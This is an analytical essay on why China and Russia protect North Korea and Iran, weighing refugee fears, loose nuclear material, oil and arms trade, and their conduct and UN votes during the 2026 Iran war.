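| US State Department | North Koreans in China, 2000 | 75,000–125,000 |
| South Korean unification ministry | Long-term migrants in China, about 2002 | 10,000 |
| Private groups | North Koreans in China, about 2002 | Up to 300,000 |
| US State Department | North Koreans in China, 2006 | 30,000–50,000 |
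| Robinson | North Koreans in China, 2009 | About 10,000 |
| Bank of Korea | People leaving the North after reunification | Up to 3 million |

According to Human Rights Watch's *The Invisible Exodus* (2002), the highest estimate of the number of North Koreans in China during the famine years came from groups that surveyed villages near the border and extrapolated. For his 2009 figure, Robinson randomly sampled 108 sites in three provinces, with a separate estimate for Yanbian (*North Korea*, 2010). He attributed the fall in numbers since 1998 to tighter border security, onward migration to South Korea and other countries, and lower expectations of life in China.

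The Bank of Korea's estimate of 3 million is about one in eight North Koreans. The bank assumed reunification and expected most of them to go south. Thompson and Freeman thought many more would head for China if the government fell and the southern border stayed shut. Freeman's own estimate for a crisis ranges from hundreds of thousands to millions. These are all guesses about an event with no close precedent. Robinson noted that several aid groups had predicted mass flight in the 2000s that never happened.

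### Chinese camps and plans to seal the border

In December 2017, a document attributed to China Mobile, the state telecom company, appeared online. According to Defense One's *China May Be Preparing Refugee Sites in Case of a Korean War* (2017), the company had tested phone signals at five possible refugee settlements in Changbai County, on the North Korean border. Freeman mentions reports of more sites in the cities of Tumen and Hunchun, and of temporary housing already built in a few places. Business Insider (2017) noted that China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the reports but did not deny that the plans existed.

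One Free Korea's blog post *China leaks contingency plan for N. Korea collapse* summarises a Kyodo News report on alleged Chinese army plans for camps holding up to 1,500 people, with teams to question arrivals and turn away anyone they considered dangerous. Camps of this size would not hold a mass exodus. Chinese officials reportedly thought they could cope with 300,000 refugees but might have to seal the border, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable described by CBS News.

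If larger numbers of refugees fled, China would probably try to stop them before they arrived. Sun describes a widely expected plan for a refugee zone 10 to 30 kilometres deep on the North Korean side of the border. Mastro (2018), in *China's policy toward contingencies in North Korea*, confirms that China has plans to seal the border and might send forces across it to do so. Mastro puts the number of armed police in north-east China at about 50,000.

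Chinese officials evidently take the danger seriously. But any neighbour of North Korea would plan for refugees, so China's plans do not show how much this fear affects its sanctions policy.

### How North Korea can profit from the fear

A weak government can use a neighbour's fear of refugees to win concessions. In *Weapons of Mass Migration* (2010), the political scientist Kelly Greenhill studies this kind of coercion, in which someone deliberately creates or threatens a mass movement of people to put pressure on another state. Greenhill argues that it partly explains China's position on North Korea's nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, says in his endorsement of Greenhill that dictators have used the tactic about once a year over the past half century.

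*Migrants as a Weapons System* (2023) explains that democracies are especially vulnerable because refugees divide their voters. China does not have that problem, but its border region is poor and has a large Korean minority. In Greenhill's account, much of the pressure on China came from activists and aid groups, who filmed staged escapes to embarrass Beijing. Tufts Hemispheres' *Migration as a Political Tool* (2026), a review of Greenhill's book, says this pressure increased North Korea's bargaining power, although the activists were not trying to help Kim's government.

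North Korea may be able to keep Chinese fuel and food coming without threatening anyone. If Beijing believes that a shortage of either would send people across the Tumen, it has a reason to keep supplying both. In the pressure condition, anything that makes q and C look large helps the client, so it can benefit from appearing fragile.

A government could also create an exodus deliberately. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people leave for the United States from the port of Mariel, including some from prisons and mental institutions. Thompson and Freeman thought North Korea might threaten something similar to extract benefits from China, but knew of no case in which it had done so. Robinson believes North Korea did allow large movements into China in 1998, probably to relieve hunger at home rather than to blackmail Beijing.

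Carrying out such a threat would be dangerous for Kim. East Germany's government fell soon after its citizens found a way out through Hungary in 1989. A former North Korean refugee told The Korea Times (2023) that China deports escapees because it worries that an open border could bring down the Kim government. China fears a collapse because of the refugees it would cause, but if the former refugee is right, China also returns refugees partly to prevent a collapse.

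### Could China contain the flow?

Marius Grinius, a former Canadian ambassador to South Korea, called the refugee fear "a real disingenuous argument" before a Canadian parliamentary committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He had been in Thailand when it took in refugees from Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and thought China could manage too.

China has managed a large influx before, taking in nearly 300,000 refugees from Vietnam from the late 1970s and settling many of them on state farms. But most were ethnic Chinese, and resettlement took nearly a decade. In the 2010s, tens of thousands fled to China from fighting in Myanmar. Quartz's *It's time to start considering what a North Korean refugee crisis would* reports moderate international praise for the food, shelter and medical care they received, while Freeman records complaints about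 poor shelter and forced returns.

China also polices the Korean border strictly. It joined the UN refugee convention in 1982, but treats North Koreans who cross without permission as illegal migrants and sends them back, often to severe punishment. The U.S.-Korea Institute (2014) describes house-to-house searches in the north-east and the barbed-wire fences that China began building along both rivers in 2003 and 2006. These controls appear to work, judging by Robinson's figures.

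However, North Korean guards stop many people before they reach the river, and their government takes back those whom China catches. Thompson and Freeman point out that after a collapse, China would have nobody to hand people back to. China could still put soldiers along the border or hold people in camps on the North Korean side, but it might have to use force in front of foreign cameras and its own Korean minority. It could probably keep refugees from overwhelming the north-east, but doing so would be expensive and badly damage its reputation.

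China's fear of a refugee influx is reasonable, but it explains only part of Chinese policy. In 2017 Beijing accepted sanctions that severely damaged North Korean industry, and no mass exodus followed. South Korea, where most escapees settle, received roughly 1,100 a year from 2017 to 2019, fewer than half as many as in 2009. Tight border controls may explain the low figures, but they are still evidence against the idea that any serious economic pressure will drive large numbers of people into China.

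A government worried mainly about refugees would also want a plan with Seoul, since opening North Korea's southern border would draw people away from China, but Beijing refused to discuss the subject for years. Sun argues that if China wanted only stability, peace and denuclearization, it would have less reason to oppose unification led by South Korea, which could eventually bring all three. Refugees could still be one reason for the opposition, since the transition might be chaotic, but Sun concludes that Beijing cares more about the future of the American alliance with Seoul.

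Fear of refugees is also a more respectable reason for protecting Kim than wanting to keep a buffer. It can explain why China will not cut off North Korea's oil or food, but it does not easily explain why China joined Russia in blocking an expert panel on Iran, whose citizens have no direct route to China.

### Displacement from Iran in 2026

China and Iran do not share a border. Russia could receive Iranian refugees through Armenia or Azerbaijan, or by ship across the Caspian Sea, but most people fleeing Iran would reach Turkey, Iraq or another neighbour first.

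The war that began in February 2026 displaced many Iranians, mostly for a short time and within Iran. UNHCR's *One Month Impact Report* (2026) cites Iranian government estimates that up to 3.2 million people had temporarily left home, while about 60,600 Iranians had crossed into neighbouring countries. In mid-April, crossings were still below their pre-war level and were mostly for routine travel, family visits and precautionary trips, according to ReliefWeb (2026).

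UNHCR (2026) later reported 636,400 crossings out of Iran by 31 October and 534,800 back by 28 September. Everyone who had moved temporarily within Iran had returned by 7 July. The agency estimated that 143,600 Iranians crossed into Armenia between the start of the war and late September, and that 134,800 crossed back. Even if the remaining 8,800 had all gone on to Russia, that would have been a small number for so large a country. Azerbaijan kept its land border closed to nearly all non-commercial traffic.

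Iran's government survived and public order largely held, so the war does not show what a collapse would do. A civil war in a country of about 90 million could displace many more people than this war did. But geography would still protect China, and other countries would lie between Russia and most of the refugees.

### Warheads, uranium and scientists

A collapse in North Korea could itself spread nuclear weapons. The country probably has dozens of warheads, as well as bomb material and scientists who know how to make more. If the government lost control, an officer might keep a warhead to bargain with, a guard might sell uranium, or an unpaid scientist might work for another state. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian army kept control of the Soviet warheads, but smugglers still obtained bomb material. Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague in 1994.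 North Korea might not have a functioning army to guard its stocks after a collapse.

Chinese officers told Mastro that they had plans to secure North Korea's nuclear weapons and material. Using data from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, she calculated that Chinese troops would control about 44 percent of the North's priority nuclear sites if they advanced 50 kilometres, and all of them if they advanced 100. American troops might take weeks or months to get there. But her calculation covers only known sites. Later in 2018, researchers publicly identified a suspected enrichment plant near Pyongyang, at Kangson, more than 100 kilometres from China. Soldiers could also have moved warheads elsewhere.

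The two governments might not agree on what securing the weapons means. Mastro thought China's priority would be preventing radioactive contamination, and that it might keep dangerous materials out of China without doing enough to stop them from leaving North Korea by sea or air. Chinese scholars also worried that South Korea might seize the North's nuclear material. Chinese and American officers reportedly began to discuss such contingencies in late 2017, but Mastro expected the chance for such talks to end once Xi had started to repair relations with Kim.

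Preferring stability can therefore be partly a nonproliferation policy. A government that cares only about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons might value disarmament at 10 points and put the harm from escaped warheads at 60. If it thinks a collapse has a one-in-three chance of releasing them, the expected harm from a collapse, C, is 20. If pressure has a 5 percent chance of disarming the client and a 3 percent chance of toppling it, the expected gain is 0.5 and the expected loss is 0.6. This government would refuse to apply the pressure, even though it cares nothing for the client's rulers.

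But protecting the regime also contributes to proliferation. A collapse becomes more dangerous each year that North Korea adds to its arsenal. A stable government can also spread nuclear technology on purpose, as North Korea did when it helped Syria build a reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. And if China were mainly worried about loose weapons, it would have good reason to keep investigators looking for smuggled nuclear goods and to plan with Washington for a collapse.

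Iran has no known nuclear warheads, but inspectors already cannot account for its uranium enriched to 60 percent. If the government fell, its successors might not know where all of the uranium was either.

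## How much trade, oil and arms sales explain

War, collapse and escaped warheads may never happen, but lost trade is certain. A patron that enforces an embargo gives up income from the first day, whether or not the client disarms. If *T* is that loss, the pressure condition becomes

**pN > qC + T.**

Unlike N and C, the trade loss (T) is not multiplied by a small probability, so even a modest loss can change a patron's decision. In the earlier table, the patron that agreed to sanctions expected a gain (pN) of 2.0 and a loss (qC) of 1.5. It would have refused if it also stood to lose more than 0.5 in trade, a twentieth of the value it placed on disarmament.

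Trade can motivate a patron in several ways. The country as a whole may need what the client sells, above all oil. Particular firms and border provinces may profit from trade that hardly affects the national economy. Or the government may care little about the income and trade to keep the client dependent. A national need could lead a government to support its client even when doing so damages its relations with other states, while local profits are more likely to lead officials to ignore sanctions violations.

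### Who depends on whom

China accounts for about 98 percent of North Korea's official trade. Trade between the two countries was worth $2.73 billion in 2025, according to Chinese customs figures in The Standard's *China-North Korea trade recovers to near pre-pandemic levels*. China's total goods trade was about $6.35 trillion, based on totals in BOFIT's *China posts strong growth in goods exports and flat import performance* (2026), so North Korea accounted for roughly $1 in every $2,300.

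The 98 percent figure overstates Beijing's leverage over North Korea because it leaves out income from weapons and theft. DW's *How China keeps North Korea's economy alive* (2026) cites a South Korean estimate that arms for Russia have earned Pyongyang between $7 billion and $13.8 billion since 2023. North Korea's recorded exports in 2025 were only $469 million, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026). Officials in Seoul think Pyongyang spends some of the arms money on Chinese oil and food, which would mean that Russia is indirectly paying Chinese exporters through its weapons purchases for the war in Ukraine.

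The tanker-tracking company Kpler estimates that 87.2 percent of Iran's crude exports go to China, according to Adler, in *Where are Iran's allies?* Iran supplied about 1.38 million barrels a day in 2025. That was 13.4 percent of China's seaborne crude imports, according to Brookings' *How is China positioning itself as Iran's regime teeters?* (2026), or about 12 percent of its total crude imports, including pipeline oil. Ayres, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *China-Iran Fact Sheet*, written for a commission that advises the US Congress, value the oil at $31.2 billion and estimate that it funds about 45 percent of Iran's government budget.

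Chinese customs do not record this oil as Iranian. The table includes it.

| Partner | Goods trade with China, 2025 | Share of China's goods trade |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $108 billion | 1.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | $108 billion | 1.7% |
| Iran | $41.2 billion | 0.6% |
| North Korea | $2.7 billion | 0.04% |

*Why Are China and Russia Not Rushing to Help Iran?* (Gabuev and Umarov, 2026) describes China's trade with the Emirates as almost ten times its trade with Iran, which is true only if oil is excluded. With oil included, China still trades more than twice as much with each of these two Gulf states as with Iran. Both have reason to fear an Iranian bomb, so if Beijing simply followed its trade, it would lean towards them.

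### What Iranian oil is worth to China

The discount is the easiest benefit to measure. Ayres and colleagues put it at $8 to $10 a barrel, which comes to $4 billion to $5 billion a year on 1.38 million barrels a day. That is less than 2 percent of what China spent on imported crude in 2025. A Kpler analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2025) estimated the discount at about 8 percent, which would make the saving even smaller.

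China has a larger interest in the world price of oil. If Iranian oil disappeared from the market and crude prices everywhere rose by a hypothetical $5 a barrel, China would pay about $21 billion more a year for its imports. That gives China a sound economic reason to oppose a total embargo. But India, Japan and South Korea also import most of their oil, and they stopped buying from Iran in 2019 under American pressure, so the need for imported oil alone cannot explain why China kept buying from Iran.

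China could also do without Iranian oil for some time. Erica Downs calculates in *Where China Gets Its Oil*, published by the Center on Global Energy Policy, that China had 1.2 billion barrels in onshore storage in early January 2026, enough to replace 104 days of net imports. The same stock would replace imports from Iran alone for more than two years.

Events since the war began support the judgement Brookings published in January, that China's interests in Iran were "not existential or even critical". In July and August 2026 China imported about 530,000 barrels a day of Iranian crude through the Strait of Hormuz, 48 percent less than before the war, according to The National's *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war* (2026). Energy Connects' *Iran's Oil Lifeline Faces 'Biggest Test Yet' as China Steps Back* reported that Beijing restricted fuel exports and for a while told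 small refineries to keep producing even at a loss. China still avoided a severe shortage.

### The small refineries and the border traders

China's big state oil companies have avoided Iranian oil since 2018 or 2019, according to The Star's *FACTBOX-China's heavy reliance on Iranian oil imports* (2026). They have foreign partners and need access to dollars, so American sanctions could do them serious harm. The main buyers are independent refineries that traders call "teapots", mostly in Shandong province. Their margins are so thin that a discount of a few dollars a barrel can decide whether they make a profit, and few of them have many foreign assets that Washington could freeze.

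A cargo typically leaves Iran on an old tanker whose crew switches off the tracking signal. Off Malaysia, the crew pumps the oil into another ship, and traders write new papers that give Malaysia as its origin. Downs notes that China recorded 1.3 million barrels a day of Malaysian crude in 2025, although Malaysia had produced only 535,000 a day the year before. After Malaysia announced a crackdown on these transfers in July 2025, some traders seem to have started labeling the oil as Indonesian. China's recorded imports from Indonesia averaged 291,000 barrels a day that year, up from fewer than 3,000. The refineries pay in Chinese currency through small regional banks and front companies, often in Hong Kong.

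Some of the trade involves the Chinese state more directly. *How China Secretly Pays Iran for Oil and Avoids U.S. Sanctions* (Norman and Areddy, 2025) describes a barter channel in which a buyer connected to a state-owned trader deposits money with an obscure intermediary, which pays Chinese contractors to build infrastructure in Iran. A state insurer covers the projects. Chinese customs, which is also a central agency, has almost certainly noticed false labels on about a tenth of the country's crude imports, so Beijing evidently tolerates the trade.

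The refineries show no particular loyalty to Iran. IranWire reported that by mid-2026 the discount on Iranian oil had shrunk to between 50 cents and a dollar a barrel, and the refineries were less inclined to buy.

Trade across the North Korean border also matters little to China as a whole but a great deal to a few places. Liaoning province handled nearly 54 percent of China's trade with the North in the first ten months of 2025, according to Sino-NK's *Business as Usual* (2025). Its share was worth $1.15 billion, 75.5 percent more than a year earlier. Traders in the border city of Dandong, who make many of the deals, welcomed the end of the UN expert panel. But the trade is a small part of Liaoning's economy, which produces more than 3 trillion yuan a year. A $350 million road bridge at Dandong was still closed in late 2025, more than 14 years after work began. If local business interests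 decided China's policy, the bridge would probably have opened, although Pyongyang may be responsible for some of the delay.

### Two orders in May 2026

On 24 April 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Hengli, a private company in Liaoning whose refinery can process 400,000 barrels a day. It was the largest Chinese refinery that Washington had yet blacklisted over Iranian oil. Hengli said it had never traded with Iran. Kpler (2026) could not identify the buyers, but found that about 202,000 barrels a day of Iranian crude arrived in 2025 on the island where Hengli has its refinery. Four days after the sanctions, the Treasury was preparing to warn banks to avoid teapot refineries, according to *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China's 'teapot' refineries* (Mueller, 2026).

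Beijing responded with two instructions that seem to contradict each other. Shortly before a holiday that began on 1 May, its financial regulator verbally told the largest banks to stop new yuan loans to Hengli and four other refineries under American sanctions, but not to call in existing loans. Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) cites anonymous sources for this order. On 2 May the commerce ministry publicly ordered companies not to recognise, enforce or observe the American sanctions on the same five firms. This was the first use of rules from 2021, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026). Under those rules, a refinery can sue a bank or supplier that drops it to comply with the sanctions.

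The two orders make sense if Beijing wanted to defy Washington in public without endangering its state banks, which need access to dollars. Those banks have quietly complied with American sanctions on Iran and North Korea before. In earlier years Beijing sent Iranian business through one smaller lender, the Bank of Kunlun, to protect the rest. Even after the commerce ministry's order, S&P Global (2026) reported, refineries still had trouble getting finance, and some were setting up new companies and bank accounts in case Washington sanctioned them next.

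### The missing $400 billion

China might also use trade to make Iran dependent on it. Large investments would serve that purpose. In March 2021 the two governments signed a 25-year cooperation plan under which China supposedly promised to invest $400 billion, but neither has published the full text. The figure comes from an 18-page draft that The New York Times obtained in 2020, according to Jordan News. The Week's *Why Iran experts are skeptical about the significance of Tehran's new deal* quotes Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, who founded a think tank on Iran's economy, calling the $400 billion figure "completely made up".

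Hardly any of the $400 billion has arrived. Reuters' *What are China's economic interests in Iran?* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, of just under $5 billion in Chinese investment in Iran since 2007, compared with almost $15 billion in Saudi Arabia. In *The Architecture of Iran–China Engagement*, the Iranian commentator Sameni counts $4.7 billion since 2005. Roughly $2 billion of that came after the plan was signed, which would be half a percent of the $400 billion in more than four years. The Wire China's *How China Gets Caught Between Iran and the U.S.*, also using the American Enterprise Institute's data, reports a larger total of about $9 billion over ten years, but nothing since 2018. The barter channel may have financed up to $8.4 billion of construction in 2024 alone, but Iran paid for that work with oil, so it was a purchase rather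 than Chinese investment.

Chinese companies mostly stayed away because they feared American sanctions. The state oil company CNPC, for example, gave up its share of a giant Iranian gas field in 2019.

Sanctions made Iran dependent on China by driving away its other customers. Iran takes part of its oil payments in Chinese goods, and Iran International suggests that Beijing can also use its purchases as leverage in negotiations with Washington. China could get these political benefits just by continuing to buy cheap oil, so the trade is weak evidence of a plan to control Iran.

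China does not need Iran's current rulers in order to keep buying Iranian oil. Gabuev and Umarov argue that any successor government would have to deal with China, its main customer. Saudi Arabia, an American partner, sells China more oil than Iran does. A new government in Tehran that escaped sanctions might stop selling its oil at a discount, but it would have little reason to refuse to sell to China.

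### Russia's reactor at Bushehr

Russia has sometimes put off or given up income from Iran. In January 1995 it signed a contract to complete a nuclear power reactor at Bushehr (Dawn, *Iran's first nuclear power plant*). Digges (2007) valued the plant at $800 million. A Siberian factory had the first load of fuel ready in April 2005, but Russia did not begin delivering it until December 2007 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia delivers fuel for the Bushehr plant in Iran*, 2008).

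Russia said that Iran was behind on its payments, while Iran blamed Western pressure. In March 2007 The New York Times reported that Russia had threatened to withhold the fuel unless Iran suspended enrichment. Both governments denied the report, according to RFE/RL's *Russia, Iran Deny Report Of Enrichment Ultimatum* (2007). Crail's *Bushehr Fuel Loading Commences* cites diplomatic sources who later said that Moscow had held up construction to put pressure on Iran. Missed payments and a wish to pressure Iran may both explain the delay, since an unpaid contractor has its own reason to stop work. If Iran was behind on its payments, Moscow gave up less by delaying than it appears.

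Russia also protected the project by obtaining an exemption in the UN sanctions for reactors of the Bushehr type and by persuading Iran in 2005 to return the spent fuel, from which Iran might otherwise have extracted plutonium. Washington then dropped its objections. Technicians began loading the reactor in August 2010, and it started supplying electricity the following year. Russia had agreed to sell Iran fuel for at least ten years, and its state nuclear company owned the specifications for making it. Russia's income from the project was therefore delayed but not lost, and Iran now depended on Russia for fuel.

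### The S-300 missiles

Russia's suspension of the S-300 sale is clearer evidence that Moscow would give up money. In 2007 Russia agreed to sell Iran $800 million of these air defence missiles, which would have made Iranian nuclear sites harder to bomb. *Russia Completes S-300 Delivery to Iran* (Brady 2016) reports that President Dmitry Medvedev, under pressure from the United States and Israel, suspended the deal in September 2010 to comply with that June's UN arms embargo. Medvedev may have gone further than the embargo required, because its definition of missiles did not clearly cover surface-to-air missiles. Russia returned Iran's advance payment, and Iran sued for almost $4 billion, TASS reported.

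In return, Russia got better relations with the United States, which had lifted sanctions on Russia's arms export agency in May 2010. Moscow put its commercial and political interests with Washington ahead of those with Iran.

Vladimir Putin lifted the ban on supplying Iran with S-300 missiles in April 2015, shortly after Iran and the major powers agreed on the outline of the nuclear deal. Moscow began an oil-for-goods swap with Iran at the same time, which The Moscow Times' *Russia Lifts Ban on S-300 Missiles to Iran, Strikes Oil Deal* (2015) described as a sign that Moscow wanted a head start before sanctions ended. Russia and Iran signed a new missile contract that year, and delivery was completed in late 2016, six years late.

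### Russia as customer and competitor

Gabuev and Umarov estimate that Russia has spent more than $4 billion on Iranian weapons since 2022, mostly on Shahed attack drones. Russia has sold Iran helicopters, training jets, armoured vehicles and rifles. Iran agreed in 2023 to buy Su-35 fighter jets, but as of July 2025 there was no confirmation that any had arrived, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Adversary Entente Task Force Update, July 2, 2025* (2025). The drones gave Russia a military reason to protect Iran that it lacked in 2010, although Russia has since learned to build them itself.

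Russia and Iran are also rivals in the oil market. The teapots are the main buyers of the Russian crude that reaches China by sea. In 2025 they bought more Iranian oil because it was cheaper, and Downs lists this and new American sanctions on Russian companies among the reasons Russia's crude exports to China fell by 150,000 barrels a day. She expects that the teapots would probably buy more from Russia if they lost access to Iranian oil.

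Iran's isolation can hurt or help Russia, depending on whether Iranian oil still reaches the market. Sanctions that leave China as Iran's only large customer push Iranian oil into the discount market where Russia also has to sell. But Russia gains if sanctions keep foreign companies from developing Iran's fields, or if a war stops Iran's tankers, because a smaller supply of Iranian oil raises the price of Russian oil. Russia exports roughly 5 million barrels of crude a day, so each $1 rise in the price per barrel is worth about $1.8 billion a year, more than twice the value of the S-300 contract.

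China's imports from Russia rose by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2026, to $74 billion, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026). Imports would be expected to rise if Russia was replacing Iranian oil at higher prices, but the total covers all goods, so it doesn't prove that this happened. It also doesn't show that Moscow wanted the war.

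### Enforcement and vetoes

Trade explains weak enforcement well. A teapot refinery that buys a relabelled cargo or a Dandong trader who ships forbidden machinery profits immediately, and the officials who could stop them would gain little by doing so. If the central government doesn't insist on enforcement, this trade can continue without anyone in Beijing deciding that the client's government must survive.

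National leaders decide whether to veto a Security Council resolution, and China's votes on North Korea do not follow its trade. In 2017 China voted to ban most of the goods it was buying from the North. When it vetoed new sanctions in May 2022, it had much less trade to lose, because trade was only beginning to recover from the pandemic. Russia, which also vetoed the sanctions, had very little trade with the North, and the first reports that it was buying North Korean shells came months later.

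China's oil purchases are an equally poor explanation for its votes on Iran. The UN resolutions that Western governments say came back into force in 2025 do not ban buying Iranian oil, so China could have accepted them and kept buying. A working expert panel might have given Washington new sanctions targets by naming more Chinese shipping firms and front companies, but by November 2025 the United States had already sanctioned 366 companies and other entities in China and Hong Kong over Iran without the panel's help.

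Russia had more to lose from the restored resolutions, since an arms embargo would outlaw its sales of aircraft to Iran. But it voted for the embargo in 2010 even though it stood to lose an $800 million missile contract. Its need for weapons better explains its veto in March 2024, after the North Korea panel had begun to report on the arms Russia was buying. Russia was paying for those arms, so if they were the reason for the veto, it was protecting its war effort rather than its income.

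## The 2026 Iran war as a test of the motives

Vetoes and trade figures are indirect evidence of a patron's motives, because a government gives up little by casting a veto and may have several reasons to do so. The war that began on 28 February 2026 made protecting Iran riskier. The opening American and Israeli strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. If China and Russia put the survival of Iran's government first, they now had to decide what to risk for it.

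### The war up to December 2026

Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and its Gulf neighbours, and stopped most traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 21 April the United States extended the ceasefire indefinitely, and on 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lifted their blockades of the strait and the ports.

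The memorandum held for three weeks. On 8 July the United States resumed air strikes, saying that Iran had attacked merchant ships in the strait. At an emergency session, the Security Council heard appeals to carry out the deal before the fighting got worse (United Nations, 2026). In September the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement in Yemen, launched an offensive that spread the war towards the Red Sea.

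Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported that Iran's talks with Qatari mediators ended around the start of November with revised proposals but no breakthrough. The Irish Times' *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue* (2026) reported that China and Russia warned against renewed military action. By early December the talks had stalled. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that both sides were still carrying out strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, that the US was again blockading Iran's ports, and that Iran still claimed control of the strait. Iran's government had survived nine months of war without any patron fighting for it.

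### What each motive predicts

China and Russia have opposite interests in the price of oil, so an energy motive predicts different conduct from each.

| What the patron puts first | While the government is in danger | On a ceasefire | On the nuclear programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of Iran's government | Gives costly help at once | Wants one quickly | Shields Iran from demands |
| Energy | China presses both sides to reopen Hormuz; Russia has little reason to hurry | China wants one quickly; Russia gains from delay | No clear prediction |
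| Weakening the United States | Gives enough help to keep Iran fighting | Prefers delay | No clear prediction |
| Nonproliferation | Tries to secure the uranium | Wants one that brings inspectors back | Presses for inspections and withholds missile technology |

Some of these predictions overlap. For instance, a Chinese push for a ceasefire would be consistent with wanting to save the Iranian government, secure oil or get inspectors back into Iran, but not with wanting to exhaust the United States.

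The pressure condition, pN > qC, describes a patron deciding whether to put pressure on its client. In this war the United States and Israel supplied the pressure, and the patrons had to decide whether to relieve it. Let *d* be the amount by which a patron's help lowers the chance of collapse, and let *K* be the cost of helping, including the risk of a clash with the United States. If *C* is again the patron's loss from a collapse, helping pays only if

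**dC > K.**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 50. Sending air defence crews would lower the chance of collapse by 20 percentage points, a benefit of 10 to the patron, but would have a downside of 40. Passing on satellite images would lower the chance by 2 points, a benefit of 1, with a downside of 0.5. The patron therefore sends the images but not the crews. An observer who knew every figure except C could work out roughly how much the patron values the regime. Refusing to send crews implies that C is below 200 (40 divided by 0.2). Sending images implies that C is above 25 (0.5 divided by 0.02), provided the patron has no other reason to send them.

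A patron can therefore stay out of a war and still care enough about the regime to veto a resolution to protect it. The war can refute an absolute order of priorities, in which no cost of saving the regime is too high, but not a milder preference. Inaction is also weak evidence of the patron's priorities if it expects the government to survive without help, because d is then close to zero. The day before the war, Chatham House judged that American strikes were unlikely to bring down the government without a full-scale invasion. If Chinese officials thought the same, they could stay out without expecting to lose much.

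### The first two weeks

Outside observers were less confident once the bombing started. On 10 March Gabuev and Umarov wrote that a few days of attacks had brought Iran's government to the brink of collapse, and that neither Russia nor China had offered tangible support beyond some reported Russian targeting data. Neither country has sent troops since.

Russia's modern air defence systems, aircraft and missiles were committed to the war in Ukraine, and Moscow was negotiating with Washington about that war. A large rescue would have required major sacrifices from Moscow however much it valued the Iranian government, so the lack of one is only modest evidence that Moscow was indifferent.

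China's conduct is the better test because, unlike Russia, it was not fighting a war and had far more industrial capacity to spare. Sun writes in *Why China Won't Help Iran* (Foreign Affairs, March) that China's foreign ministry used its harshest language about the killing of Khamenei and was milder about the campaign as a whole. The ministry asked all "relevant parties," including Iran, to stop military operations, and affirmed the sovereignty of the Gulf states that Iran was bombing.

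China broke no commitment to Iran when it chose not to protect it in March. Feigenbaum (2026) argued in *Beijing Doesn't Think Like Washington—and the Iran Conflict Shows Why* that commentators misread Chinese policy when they assume it rests on alliances and the obligations that come with them. Gabuev and Umarov similarly note that China has never offered its partners security guarantees and has watched the United States struggle with its own. The war is still a test of China's motives, because a government can protect something it values without having promised to.

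### Two votes on Gulf resolutions

On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817, which Bahrain had drafted for the Gulf states and Jordan, with thirteen votes in favour. The resolution condemned Iran's "egregious attacks" on its neighbours as a breach of international law and demanded that they stop, but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. China and Russia could each have vetoed it, but both abstained. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China "had no choice but to abstain" because the draft did not reflect the root cause of the conflict in a balanced way (Mishra 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*).

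Russia then offered its own draft, which urged all parties to stop fighting without naming any of them. It received four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions. Latvia's ambassador said she agreed with the text's aims but could not support it from a state that had been violating those principles for years.

On 7 April both powers vetoed a second Bahraini draft, on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Bahrain had started with a much stronger text. Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*, trace the changes:

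1. The first version authorised "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, which is the UN's usual wording for military force. Russia, China and France objected.
2. The second authorised only defensive means.
3. The last contained no authorisation at all. It "strongly encourages" states that use the strait to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships, and demands that Iran stop attacking them.

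Eleven members voted for the final draft, and Colombia and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). JURIST's *UN Security Council vetoes resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the draft treated Iran as the only source of the conflict, and that Fu again called the text unbalanced. Donald Trump had warned that morning that a "whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not agree to a deal. Fu also argued that adopting the resolution during such a threat would have sent the wrong message, according to The Week's *How China's behind-the-scenes role helped secure US-Iran ceasefire* (2026).

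The Gulf states sponsored both drafts, so a wish to please them cannot explain why China and Russia let one pass and blocked the other. Both texts also blamed Iran. The clearest difference is that the second, on Hormuz, encouraged other governments to send warships. In 2011 China and Russia had abstained on a resolution that authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and NATO's air campaign against Gaddafi followed. The Hormuz draft no longer authorised anything, but Washington might still have cited it to justify a larger naval campaign.

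The veto is only weak evidence against an energy motive. More than half of China's imported oil comes from the Middle East, but the resolution was unlikely to reopen the strait, as Lederer and Amiri noted, so China gave up little oil by blocking it. Talking to Tehran was a more direct way for Beijing to reopen the strait.

### China and the April ceasefire

A week before the veto, China and Pakistan had jointly proposed an immediate ceasefire and the reopening of the strait. Pakistan's foreign minister told Axios that the plan came together during his visit to Beijing on 31 March (*China and Pakistan present new Iran deal*, 2026).

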